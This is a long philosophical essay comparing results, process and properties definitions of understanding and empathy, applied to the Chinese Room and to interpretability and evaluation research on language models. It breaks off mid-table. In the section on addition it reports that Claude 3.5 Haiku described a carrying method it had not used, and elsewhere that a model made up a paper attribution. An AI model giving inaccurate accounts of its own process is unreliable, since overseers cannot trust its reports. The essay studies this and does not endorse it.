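Supporters of the other minds reply say that we know other people understand Chinese only from their behaviour, so we should judge a computer with the same behaviour in the same way. If they are right, we have no grounds for the premise that the program could run without understanding. Searle answers by distinguishing what understanding is from how we detect it. He treats behaviour as evidence, which a discovery about the process can overturn. He agrees that it would be rational, even irresistible, to ascribe intentionality to a robot that behaved just like a person if we knew nothing more about it, but he says we would stop once we learned that a man inside was shuffling symbols he didn't understand.

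Searle's distinction answers the simple form of the reply. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a harder problem. If real understanding makes no difference to behaviour, natural selection could not have favoured it. Searle could say that understanding produces the right behaviour in brains, even if a computer can produce the same behaviour by other means. Similarly, hearts evolved because they pump blood, even though mechanical pumps can do the same.

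### The verdicts

The table shows what each definition implies about the man, the rulebook and the whole room, assuming that the man hasn't memorised anything.

| | Results | Process | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man | No | No | No |
| The rulebook | No | No | Only if a stored representation is enough |
| The whole room | Yes, for written questions in Chinese | No if the rulebook is a lookup table; possibly if it is a program that computes | Depends on the required property |

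The man fails the results definition because, as Schmied's check shows, he can't answer the questions without the program. He fails the process definition because he only works out which shape to hand back, so none of his own outputs are about the story. If he memorises the rulebook, the answers become his, and his verdict under the process definition is the same as the whole room's. Under the properties definition, he has experiences, beliefs and a working brain, but none of them gives him any grasp of what the Chinese symbols mean.

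The rulebook alone doesn't understand anything by the results or process definitions, because a book gives no answers and carries out no operations, even if somebody asks it a question. But it may contain a representation of what usually happens in restaurants. The pure form of the properties definition, in which an unused feature can count, might therefore imply that a closed book understands restaurants. This seems a good reason to reject the pure form.

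The room as a whole gives the right answers, so it meets the results definition of understanding. The room would fail if the stated range of tasks included picking out a hamburger by sight, but so would an intelligent person who could communicate only by passing notes under a door.

Under the process definition, whether the room understands depends largely on how the rulebook works. If it is a lookup table, the man finds the entry that matches the story and the question, then copies out the reply. Changing the hamburger to a bowl of soup would require another entry. If it is a program that computes, he might follow a rule to mark the food as uneaten whenever a customer leaves angrily without paying. He would write this down and use it again if somebody asked whether any food was left on the plate. Searle's paper fits the program better, because the man has scratch paper in the systems reply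 and does "all the calculations in his head" when he memorises the rules. A lookup table for open conversation would also be too large to exist. So the process definition doesn't rule out the room as it rules out Block's machine, but the verdict still depends on which operations count as the right kind.

The properties definition gives different verdicts on the whole room depending on which property understanding requires. If it requires the brain's causal powers, the room fails, because the only brain in it isn't using those powers to understand Chinese. If it requires experience, there is no sign of any except the man's. Kim rates the room high on experience, presumably because of the man, but the man's experience is of matching shapes, which hardly counts towards understanding a story. If it requires the symbols to be about something, such as hamburgers, Searle and his critics disagree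 about whether they are.

A structured representation is the property the room is most likely to have. The writer Robert Wright, in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things*, says that the man's manuals contain only rules for turning one string of symbols into another, and nothing that connects the symbols to meanings. Kim likewise argues that our reaction to the room depends on picturing a fixed rulebook in which "mountain" and "river" have no systematic relation. Many readers probably do picture such a rulebook. But even Schank's programs represented the sort of information people have about restaurants, and Searle allows any formal program. The rulebook could therefore map the relations between things in as much detail as we like, and Searle would still say that the room understands nothing.

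### Whether the argument begs the question

An argument begs the question if it assumes what it is supposed to prove. Searle says it is "quite obvious" that he wouldn't understand the Chinese stories, and he seems to know this from his own experience. The philosopher Larry Hauser objects that Searle concludes he would understand nothing just because it would seem that way to him. People can be wrong about what they understand, but the objection isn't very strong here, because the man in the room can't translate a word or pick out a hamburger, which supports what he says about himself.

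A bigger problem is that the man reports only on himself. Zinbiel, in *Searle's Inside Man*, imagines a room with one slot for English notes and another for Chinese. When the man is asked in English whether he knows what they have been discussing, he writes back that he doesn't. The same question through the Chinese slot gets the reply "Of course I know", in Chinese. The English answer comes from the man's own brain, without the program. He has handled every step of the program, but Zinbiel compares his report to a review of a film he has seen one pixel at a time.

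If the room is a separate system from the man, as Zinbiel thinks, the man's "no" can't settle whether the room understands. The room's own "of course" can't settle it either, since a program could produce those words without understanding them. Searle needs the further premise that if the man doesn't understand, nothing in the room does. People who accept the systems reply deny that premise, so the argument begs the question when it is used as a proof against them.

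The Chinese Room argument also relies on our reactions to a very unusual system. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compare it to the reasoning of someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but they oscillate far too slowly to be visible. Some critics think the room similarly looks mindless because a man with a rulebook is so slow. Dennett goes further and argues that speed is essential to intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, like Block, thinks that slowness doesn't rule out a mind, and they seem to be right, at least about understanding.

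### Whether the 1980 argument was about consciousness

In 2010, Searle wrote that the Chinese Room showed that running a program isn't sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". But Wright says in the Nonzero article that Searle's original 1980 paper doesn't mention consciousness or anything equivalent to it.

Taken literally, this is incorrect. Near the end of the paper, Searle writes that a different chemistry from ours might be able to produce "consciousness, intentionality, and all the rest of it". He also cites a journal issue on consciousness in animals, and accuses supporters of the other minds reply of pretending to be under anaesthetic. But Wright is correct about the argument itself, because none of its premises mentions consciousness. Searle states his propositions in the paper's abstract in terms of intentionality. Wright notes that many philosophers ascribe intentionality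 to unconscious states and even to sentences.

If the argument were only about consciousness, it would bear on understanding only if understanding requires experience, which philosophers dispute. Consciousness may still affect how people respond to the case, since Searle asks us to imagine being the man, and we mostly imagine how that would feel.

### What philosophers say about the case

In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report a survey from October and November 2020. Of the 7,685 philosophers they invited, 1,785 completed it, and about 1,030 answered the question on the Chinese Room. Of these, 67.1% accepted or leaned towards "doesn't understand", 17.8% accepted or leaned towards "understands", and 14.9% gave some other answer. Many of them had chosen to answer extra questions, so Bourget and Chalmers also give figures for a random group who had to respond to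 this one. Those figures are 59.6% for "doesn't understand" and 14.2% for "understands", after correcting for gender and specialism and including skipped questions in the total.

PhilPapers' *Survey questions* lists the question as "Chinese room: doesn't understand or understands?" and does not specify whether to judge the man or the whole room. A philosopher who accepts the systems reply could have answered "doesn't understand" with the man in mind. In the same survey, 33.0% favoured functionalism about consciousness, almost twice the share who said the room understands. Either many functionalists reject the systems reply, or some of them were thinking of the man. Bourget and Chalmers also found that answers about the room correlated with answers about whether AI systems are or could be conscious, so some respondents may have treated the question as partly about experience.

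The majority verdict suggests that most philosophers don't use "understand" for whatever gives the right answers. They could argue that the results definition is wrong because it implies that the whole room understands Chinese, and the room doesn't. Anyone who shares their verdict on the whole room should accept this argument. But someone who is more confident of the definition than of the verdict, as Leyton-Brown and Shoham may well be, can conclude instead that the room understands. They could agree with Searle about every symbol, rule and answer in the room and still disagree with him about whether it understands, because his definition requires something that theirs does not.

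## How each definition judges a trained language model

Under the process definition, the verdict on the Chinese Room depended largely on whether its rulebook was a lookup table or a program that computes. The same question arises for a trained language model. Nobody wrote the model's rules, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether it works more like LOOK-UP, which retrieved stored distances, or like EQUATION, which calculated them.

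Most of the detailed experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, which were much less capable than the best models of late 2026, so a failure by one of those models is weak evidence about what a current model can do.

### A proof that nobody had written

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart has n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing has nearly 2n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do very much better. More precisely, for any fixed number ε above zero, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+ε) once n was large enough.

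OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May 2026 that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. As the blog Computational Complexity (2026) states the result, there is some ε above zero, and a sequence of larger and larger sets of points, for which

number of unit distances ≥ n^(1+ε)

If ε were 0.01, a set of 10¹⁰⁰ points would have at least ten such pairs per point, and a set of 10²⁰⁰ points at least a hundred. The paper has no human co-authors, though one person ran the model and two others verified the proof.

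The model can't have retrieved this proof, because nobody had written one. Its training text may have suggested the opposite result, since it presumably included Erdős's conjecture. A lookup table containing the proof would have to be as large as the one in Block's conversation machine, which is too large to build. AI systems had also settled several other well-known open problems by the end of 2026.

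A sceptic might answer that the model only recombined pieces it had stored, but recombining is very different from what LOOK-UP does. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the mathematical tools were not new, although their use on this problem appears to be, and Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told the magazine that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. But if a proof takes 50 steps, with ten plausible moves at each, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences and hardly any of them prove anything, so the model must have had some way of favouring the useful moves. Mathematicians also work mostly with tools that other people invented, and we don't take this as a sign that they don't understand them.

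The output was good by mathematicians' standards. In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first autonomously produced AI result that he found exciting in itself.

Still, one proof is a single output, and the results definition concerns a range of situations. A model may also guess when it doesn't know an answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's Claude models often, but not always, decline to answer in such cases. One of the smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, sometimes recognised a person's name and then made up a plausible answer to a question about them. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, for example, it named a well-known one that he had not written. Suppose that a model answers 60 out of 100 questions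 correctly, guesses wrongly on 20 and declines to answer the other 20.

Most wrong guesses about obscure facts are not ridiculous, but Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest allowing fewer than one ridiculous answer in a thousand. Even one ridiculous answer among those 20 guesses would put the model at ten times that limit.

The results definition allows a system to understand one subject and not another. The same model might do well in research mathematics and badly on questions of fact, so a remarkable proof doesn't show that it meets the definition for everything people ask it.

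### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

When a person can define a haiku, we usually assume that they can recognise one too. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain that this is reasonable because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of consistent ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and write haikus with the same mistake. The paper calls a set of questions a keystone if no human who misunderstood the concept could answer all of them correctly.

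A language model might misunderstand concepts in ways that no human does. It could then correctly answer the keystone questions, which are enough to test a person's understanding of a concept, and still get the concept wrong elsewhere. "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" calls this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

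To look for it, they asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Of the 224 definitions, 94.2% were correct. The models then had to classify examples as fitting the concept or not, produce examples of their own, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce lines that followed it, and then correctly identified that its own words did not rhyme.

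Where a model had defined the concept correctly, the average failure rate was 0.55 for recognising instances, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing them. In the recognition task, the models misjudged about 27.5% of the examples. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled that error rate so that 1 would correspond to chance, because random yes-or-no answers would be wrong half the time.

On these numbers, whether the models pass can depend on the stated range. Suppose the pass mark is 0.7, as Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest, and we only count correct answers. If the range consists of the three tasks in equal parts, the models average about 64% and fail. If a quarter of the questions ask for definitions instead, the average rises to about 72% and they pass. These averages are rough because the failure rates cover only concepts that the models had defined correctly. In both cases, the models would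 fail if more than a tiny fraction of their errors were ridiculous, and offering two words as a rhyme when they don't rhyme seems likely to count as ridiculous.

Mancoridis and colleagues also used a procedure that needs no human graders. A model writes new questions about a concept, answers them, and then grades the answers in a separate query. If it disagrees with itself, it has made a mistake. One Claude model correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. Across nine models, the reported rate was 0.62, again double the actual rate of disagreement.

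OpenAI's o3-mini, one of the newest models tested, did no better than average on this procedure. But it did much better on a simpler test, in which models had to recognise examples they had produced themselves. It contradicted itself on about 1.5% of these, compared with 32% for GPT-4o.

All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may do far better. There is also some doubt about the comparison with people. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that a person who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. That is convincing for rhymes, but another task was to spot psychological biases in Reddit posts, and a person who can define a bias might still struggle to do that.

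Mancoridis and colleagues count an interpretation of a concept as correct if it sorts every relevant piece of text correctly. This is a results definition with a very wide range, even though the name "potemkin" suggests a facade with nothing behind it, and so a problem with the model's process or internal properties. Their experiment gives someone who holds this definition a good reason to distrust exams designed for people, because a model's exam answers may not be representative of its other answers.

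### How a Claude model adds 36 and 59

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported an attempt to observe the process directly in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They identified "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how some features activate others.

One of the tasks was to add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The model might have memorised an enormous table of sums, like LOOK-UP, or it might have learned the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. The researchers found neither. Two paths ran in parallel:

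- One path estimated the size of the answer. It combined "near 36" with "near 60" to get "near 92".
- The other path found the last digit. It combined "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5".

The model then put the two together. Of the numbers that end in 5, the closest to 92 is 95.

The path for the last digit contains a small lookup table. There are only 100 pairs of final digits, whereas a table of every sum of two numbers below 100 would need 10,000 entries. Most people also memorise the sums of single digits. The model used the entry for 6 and 9 outside questions about sums too. For example, the entry was active when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, which gives 1995. When the researchers swapped in the entry for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. So the model is a mixture of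 LOOK-UP and EQUATION, because it retrieves a few small facts and combines them in a procedure that works for many sums.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described a different method from the one it had used. It said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Anthropic suggests this is because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic.

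This is a problem for Leyton-Brown and Shoham's idea that a system's explanations could make testing more efficient, because a tester who trusted this explanation would have evaluated a method the model never used. The mismatch is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't understand addition. People also wrongly describe how they reached an answer, and we judge their arithmetic mainly by how they do it rather than how they describe it.

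The tracing method has serious limits. Anthropic says that it captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours. But other evidence points the same way. Freeborn cites a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues, which found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of memorised answers or a fully general rule. Such partial methods might explain why language models have tended to make more mistakes with larger numbers.

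#### A network that stopped memorising

Freeborn also describes a small network that began like LOOK-UP and ended like EQUATION. The task was clock arithmetic with 113 numbers, in which you add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 110 + 5 = 115, which leaves 2. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Freeborn trained the network on 60% of them, about 7,700, and kept the rest for testing.

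The network soon got nearly all the training pairs right but still failed on most of the withheld pairs, as a lookup table would. After many thousands more training steps, its accuracy on the withheld pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier analyzed a similar network and found that it had learned to turn each number into a rotation and combine the rotations, much as you can add hours by turning the hand of a clock.

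The network's answers to the training pairs were almost the same before and after the change, so a test that used only those pairs would not have detected it. The results definition therefore needs a range that includes new cases. The change also depended on the researchers penalising large internal numbers during training, which favours simpler solutions. Without that penalty, the network would have gone on memorising.

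### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network can also generalise well and still lack the rule we expected it to learn. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It had the same general design as a language model, but its data contained only coordinates. It predicted the positions of planets in unfamiliar solar systems almost perfectly.

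Newton's law of gravitation explains these orbits by a force that depends on two masses and the distance between them. To see whether the network had learned anything like it, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further, this time to output the force on each planet. A network that already relied on Newton's law should have found this easy. They then used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, and applied it to the network's answers for five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was

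force ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which leaves out the distance and one of the masses altogether. When they gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaved as if it had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks.

They also ran a small experiment on the language models o3 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google). Each model received a planet's position at 450 points on its path and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. Most of the answers were poor, but the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. The experiment tested whether the models would recognise Newton's law in unlabelled data, which is harder than using the law when asked.

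#### Kepler's method and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues reported in *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026) that the failure came largely from how Vafa and colleagues had set up the network. The original setup divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and at the start of training the network treated neighbouring bins as unrelated. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

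The table shows how accurately they could read two kinds of quantity from the network's internal activity, where 1 is perfect.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network seems to have worked like the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses without knowing what caused them. It fitted an ellipse to the past and continued the curve. With only two positions it represented the force, as Newton would have. Two positions are enough because, over a short time step,

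next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

For example, if an object has fallen 4.9 metres after one second and 19.6 after two, then after three seconds it has fallen 2 × 19.6 − 4.9 + 9.8 = 44.1 metres, the same distance EQUATION gave. Besides the two positions, this calculation needs only the acceleration, which depends on the force.

The network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions than the Newtonian network, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone who holds the results definition should therefore prefer it, at least for ordinary orbits. Liu and colleagues think that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for understanding, and they speculate that only the Newtonian network would cope with situations very unlike its training data. This is plausible, but it would be a reason to test results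 across a wider range of situations rather than to abandon the results definition.

The contrast between LOOK-UP and EQUATION is too simple for the process definition. Fitting an ellipse isn't retrieval, since it works for planets the network has never encountered. Kepler understood the shape of orbits but not their cause, and the same seems true of the network with 100 positions. The network with two positions needed help from Liu and colleagues, who chose that number knowing what Newton's law requires.

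### World models and Othello

Liu and colleagues used probes to read the force and the ellipse from the network. A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict a fact about the world from a network's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing an input. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain information about that fact.

The best-known use of probes began with Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on transcripts of the board game Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li and colleagues trained the network only to predict the next move from the previous ones, without giving it the board or the rules. Freeborn reports that it nearly always predicted legal moves, even when they had removed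 large parts of the possible games from its training data.

Their probes classified each square as black, white or empty from the activations, with errors on about 2% of squares at best. Probes on an untrained network failed, so the information came from training. Even at a 2% error rate, if errors on different squares were independent, the probes would get all 64 squares right only about 27% of the time (0.98⁶⁴).

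A probe shows that information is present, but the network might never use it, like the man whose brain encodes the law of gravitation but who gets every question about gravity wrong. Researchers can check whether the network uses the information by changing its activations. Li and colleagues altered them so that the probe read a different board, while keeping the list of moves the same. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that board. This is strong evidence of a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world and affects behaviour.

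Later in 2023, Nanda re-examined the result and found that the network's representation was simpler than it had looked. It recorded each square as "mine" or "theirs" from the point of view of the player to move, not as black or white, and very simple probes could read it in those terms.

Vafa and colleagues reported less encouraging results in 2025. They trained networks on Othello, then gave them small new tasks in which every board had an arbitrary label of 0 or 1. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to any two lists of moves that lead to the same position, and should usually distinguish different positions. The networks did this imperfectly, and were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained a network to output the board itself, it often made mistakes that left the list of legal moves unchanged. They conclude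 that such networks often recover only "enough of" the board to work out which moves are legal.

This seems right, but some of their figures suggest that the networks retain more than that. After a little further training, the version with the same design as a language model predicted whether black or white had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the same design without earlier training on Othello. The legal moves alone aren't enough to count the discs, so the network appears to have a partial model of the board, which is most accurate where accuracy helped it to predict moves. Someone who requires a world model for understanding has to decide how complete it must be, just as someone who defines understanding by results has to decide on a pass mark.

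Anthropic used the same kind of intervention on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then used them to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered Sacramento. It would not have done so if it had been recalling a stored answer to the whole question.

### Asking a model about its own state

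The addition example suggested that a model's reports about itself can have little to do with what happens inside it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments from 2025 in which Anthropic tested this more directly. The researchers found the pattern of activations associated with a particular concept, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated exchange, and asked the model whether it noticed anything.

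A later study, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), gives the full prompt for a similar test. The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials, then asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about. The other trials are controls. Without them, a model that always said yes would get a perfect score. Naming the concept is a stricter test, because there are so many possible words that a guess is very unlikely to be right.

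Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, the newest and most capable models that Anthropic tested, did best, so later models may improve on them. Even under the most favourable conditions, Opus 4.1 succeeded only about 20% of the time, which is far too often to be luck but not often enough to be reliable. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* concludes that models have at least a "limited, functional" form of introspective awareness. It also warns that the setting is unnatural, since nobody inserts concepts into a model's activations in ordinary use.

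In Kim's terms, these experiments measure self-modelling, not experience. A car can report low oil pressure without feeling anything, and the same might be true of a language model that detects an inserted pattern. The failures don't show that experience is absent either, because people don't notice or describe everything they feel.

Probes and interventions do not help much with this question. They can show what a model represents and how it uses those representations, but researchers do not agree on which representations or processes, if any, would amount to experience. A model's own claims to have or lack feelings are also poor evidence. Its training text is full of people describing their feelings, and the addition example shows that a model can give a fluent account of itself that comes from its training text and not from observing its own process. So for someone who thinks understanding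 requires experience, the research on language models does not settle whether they understand.

### Levels of understanding and fractured understanding

Some philosophers have used the evidence about mechanisms to replace the single question of whether models understand with several smaller ones. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) distinguishes three levels:

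- Conceptual understanding, in which a model forms a feature that connects the many different ways in which something can appear.
- Understanding of the state of the world, in which a model connects features to represent facts and keeps track of changes.
- Principled understanding, in which a model no longer relies on a collection of separate facts because it has found a mechanism that links them.

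A feature for Texas that is active whether or not the word "Texas" appears would count towards the conceptual level. Connecting Texas to Austin, or keeping track of an Othello board, belongs to the second level. The network that learned clock arithmetic reached the principled level when it stopped memorising.

These levels combine the process and properties definitions, because a model contains features and carries out mechanisms. Beckmann and Queloz also point out that language models often use several different mechanisms at once. A model may therefore reach the principled level on one problem and rely on memory for another, or do both on the same problem, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it combined an estimate with a memorised table.

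Freeborn reached a similar verdict in April 2026 about deep learning, which is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Freeborn defines "systematic understanding" as requiring an internal model and reliable prediction, and the definition also rules out mere memorisation. Freeborn concludes that deep learning systems often have this understanding, and that Othello-GPT understands both the game and the state of the board. But the understanding of deep learning systems is usually "fractured". It tends to consist of many rules that each work in a limited area rather than a few general principles, and it often uses different variables from those a scientist would choose. As a result, small changes in the input can cause surprising failures.

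Part of Freeborn's test for memorisation is whether a system has compressed the data. It has done so if

length of the rule + length of what the rule leaves unexplained < length of a plain list of the data

In the clock arithmetic example, a plain list of the answers has 12,769 entries. Each entry takes about 6.8 bits, because there are 113 possible answers, so the list takes about 87,000 bits. The rule "add the numbers and keep the remainder" is much shorter. But the network that learned the rule has roughly 400,000 adjustable numbers, which would take far more space to write down than the list. Freeborn therefore uses the network's "effective" length, which is roughly the length of a description of what the network does. This is sensible, but it means someone has to work out what the network does before they can say how much it has compressed.

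Fractured understanding also seems to be common in people. Freeborn accepts that we rarely work from a few general principles when we walk, catch a ball or use language. By this verdict, deep learning systems therefore fall short of an ideal of scientific understanding, but not necessarily of ordinary human understanding.

Freeborn leaves language models for separate treatment because they raise two easily confused questions. One is whether a model understands language, and the other is whether understanding language gives it an understanding of the world that language describes.

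### Verdicts on addition and on the word "small"

Claude 3.5 Haiku is useful for comparing the definitions because researchers have studied both its answers and its mechanisms. Under the results definition, the model clearly understands addition if it only has to add two-digit numbers. It might not if the numbers have dozens of digits, unless it can write out its working or use a calculator.

The process definition also supports saying that the model understands two-digit addition, unless the definition requires the school method. That requirement would be hard to defend because it would exclude people who add 36 and 59 by working out 36 + 60 − 1. The model would not qualify if the definition required a single rule for numbers of any length. The model represents the size and last digit of a sum, and the experiment with the journal shows that it uses these representations. That should satisfy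 the properties definition if the required property is a structured representation, but whether the model has any experience is unknown.

The evidence about word meaning comes from an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages. These activated a feature for largeness, and the model then expressed that concept in the language of the question. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.

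By the results definition, the model understands "small" if it can also use the word appropriately in a wide range of sentences, which models of its generation generally could. By the process definition, it probably understands the word too, because the central step is the same whichever language the question is in, so the model is doing more than matching one string of symbols to another. The model also contains something that plays much of the role of a concept of smallness, which is enough for a properties definition that requires only a representation with the right connections to other representations.

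These connections only link text to other text. Harnad argues that words must also connect to an ability to pick things out with the senses. By that requirement, a model that understands "small" should be able to tell a small dog from a large one. Many current language models accept images and can do this, so by this standard they have a better claim to understand "small" than a model that has only processed text.

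## How each definition judges machine empathy

When someone described splashing bleach in their eye, ChatGPT replied that it was sorry to hear it. Schaich Borg and Read (2024), in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, report that people responded well to this, "even though ChatGPT has no way to feel sorry". Two people could agree that the reply was considerate but disagree about whether it was empathic, mostly because they disagree about whether empathy requires feeling.

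### Working out, sharing and caring

Psychologists often distinguish three things that people call empathy. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels. Affective empathy is feeling something like what another person feels, because they feel it. Compassion, which some researchers call empathic concern or motivational empathy, is caring about the other person's welfare and wanting to help.

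Suppose a man's dog has died. One friend realises that he is upset mainly because he blames himself for not going to the vet sooner. Another friend starts crying when he does. A third feels little grief but visits every evening for a week because she doesn't want him to be alone. Most good friends do some of each, but a person can do one without the others. Schaich Borg and Read cite medical evidence that some people have trouble working out what others know or believe but respond normally to their emotions, and that other people have the opposite problem.

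Researchers disagree about which of these to call empathy. "Everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees," the psychologist Mark Davis says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. The psychologist Daniel Batson uses "empathy" for concern about someone in need, but listed seven other states that people have called empathy, including copying someone's posture. *The Way to a Definition* quotes him saying he knew of no clear basis for preferring one set of labels to another.

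Researchers define empathy differently partly because they study it for different reasons. Neuroscientists often measure automatic responses to pictures of people in pain, which makes shared feeling seem central. Batson studied why people help each other, which concern explains better than shared feeling does. According to *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. This is a sensible standard for doctors, who would struggle to see many patients if they had to feel each one's fear.

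*The Way to a Definition* argues that understanding without feeling isn't empathy, partly because the word comes from the Greek *pathos*, which relates to feeling and suffering. A word's origin is weak evidence of what it means now. "Hysteria", for example, comes from the Greek for womb, but men can be hysterical. The paper also cites how people ordinarily use the word "empathy", which is better evidence, though that seems to vary.

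The main accounts of empathy fit the three patterns of definition. X is the one who empathises and Y is the other person.

- Results definition: X empathises with Y if and only if X's responses make Y feel understood, over a stated range of situations.
- Process definition: X empathises with Y if and only if X arrives at those responses by taking Y's perspective.
- Properties definition: X empathises with Y if and only if X shares Y's feeling or cares about Y's welfare.

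The properties definition requires both sharing another person's feelings and caring about that person, but one can occur without the other. Which of the two we require makes a large difference to some of the cases below.

### How people rate replies from AI and from humans

Some therapists use something like the results definition. Schaich Borg and Read quote one who wrote in 1992 that "the sole judge of empathy is the receiver". If that is right, we can test a machine's empathy by asking the people who receive its replies how empathetic they find them.

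In the best-known test, now mainly of historical interest, Ayers and colleagues took 195 questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors answer medical questions, and had ChatGPT answer them too. Health professionals compared the answers in this 2023 study without knowing which were ChatGPT's. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reports that the health professionals rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors', and preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of evaluations.

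The doctors were answering strangers on a free forum, so this was hardly a test of doctors at their best. ChatGPT's answers were also longer, which may matter a good deal. In a later study, ChatGPT's full answers scored higher for empathy than those of plastic surgeons and their colleagues, but its brief answers did not reliably score higher.

That later study is one of 15 in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a review by Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025). Thirteen of the 15 favoured AI, and both exceptions were in dermatology. Howcroft and colleagues pooled the 13 studies with usable data and found an average advantage for AI of 0.87 standard deviations, or about two points on a ten-point scale. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI reply would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human one about 73% of the time. But all the comparisons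 used text, the pooled ones used only ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the people rating the replies stood in for the patients.

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, gave humans a better chance. They wrote ten short descriptions of good and bad experiences, asked ten people to reply to each with compassion, and used only the replies of the five people a panel ranked highest. In a later experiment, the human replies came from volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. GPT-4 wrote the AI replies.

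The AI replies were rated higher in all four experiments. In the comparison with the crisis-line volunteers, the AI replies averaged 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and the volunteers' replies averaged 3.47. The volunteers had trained to help callers by telephone, though, and may be better at listening and asking questions than at writing a single message to a stranger.

Under the results definition, these studies are good evidence that language models from 2023 and 2024 could respond empathically in short written exchanges. They are much weaker evidence about conversations that last for months, or about how a model compares with a close friend.

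### The same words under a different label

Ovsyannikova and colleagues also told some participants which replies came from AI. In the experiment with the crisis-line volunteers, AI's lead in compassion was 0.83 points when participants didn't know the source and 0.38 when they did. The replies were the same, so knowing the source removed more than half of AI's lead.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, separated the effect of an answer's wording from the effect of who participants were told wrote it. They reused 65 of the questions from the 2023 study and asked participants to imagine being the patient. Each participant read one answer, written by either ChatGPT or a doctor, and was told, correctly or incorrectly, which of the two had written it. The table gives the average empathy ratings out of 5.

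| Actual author | Participants believed a doctor wrote it | Participants believed a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
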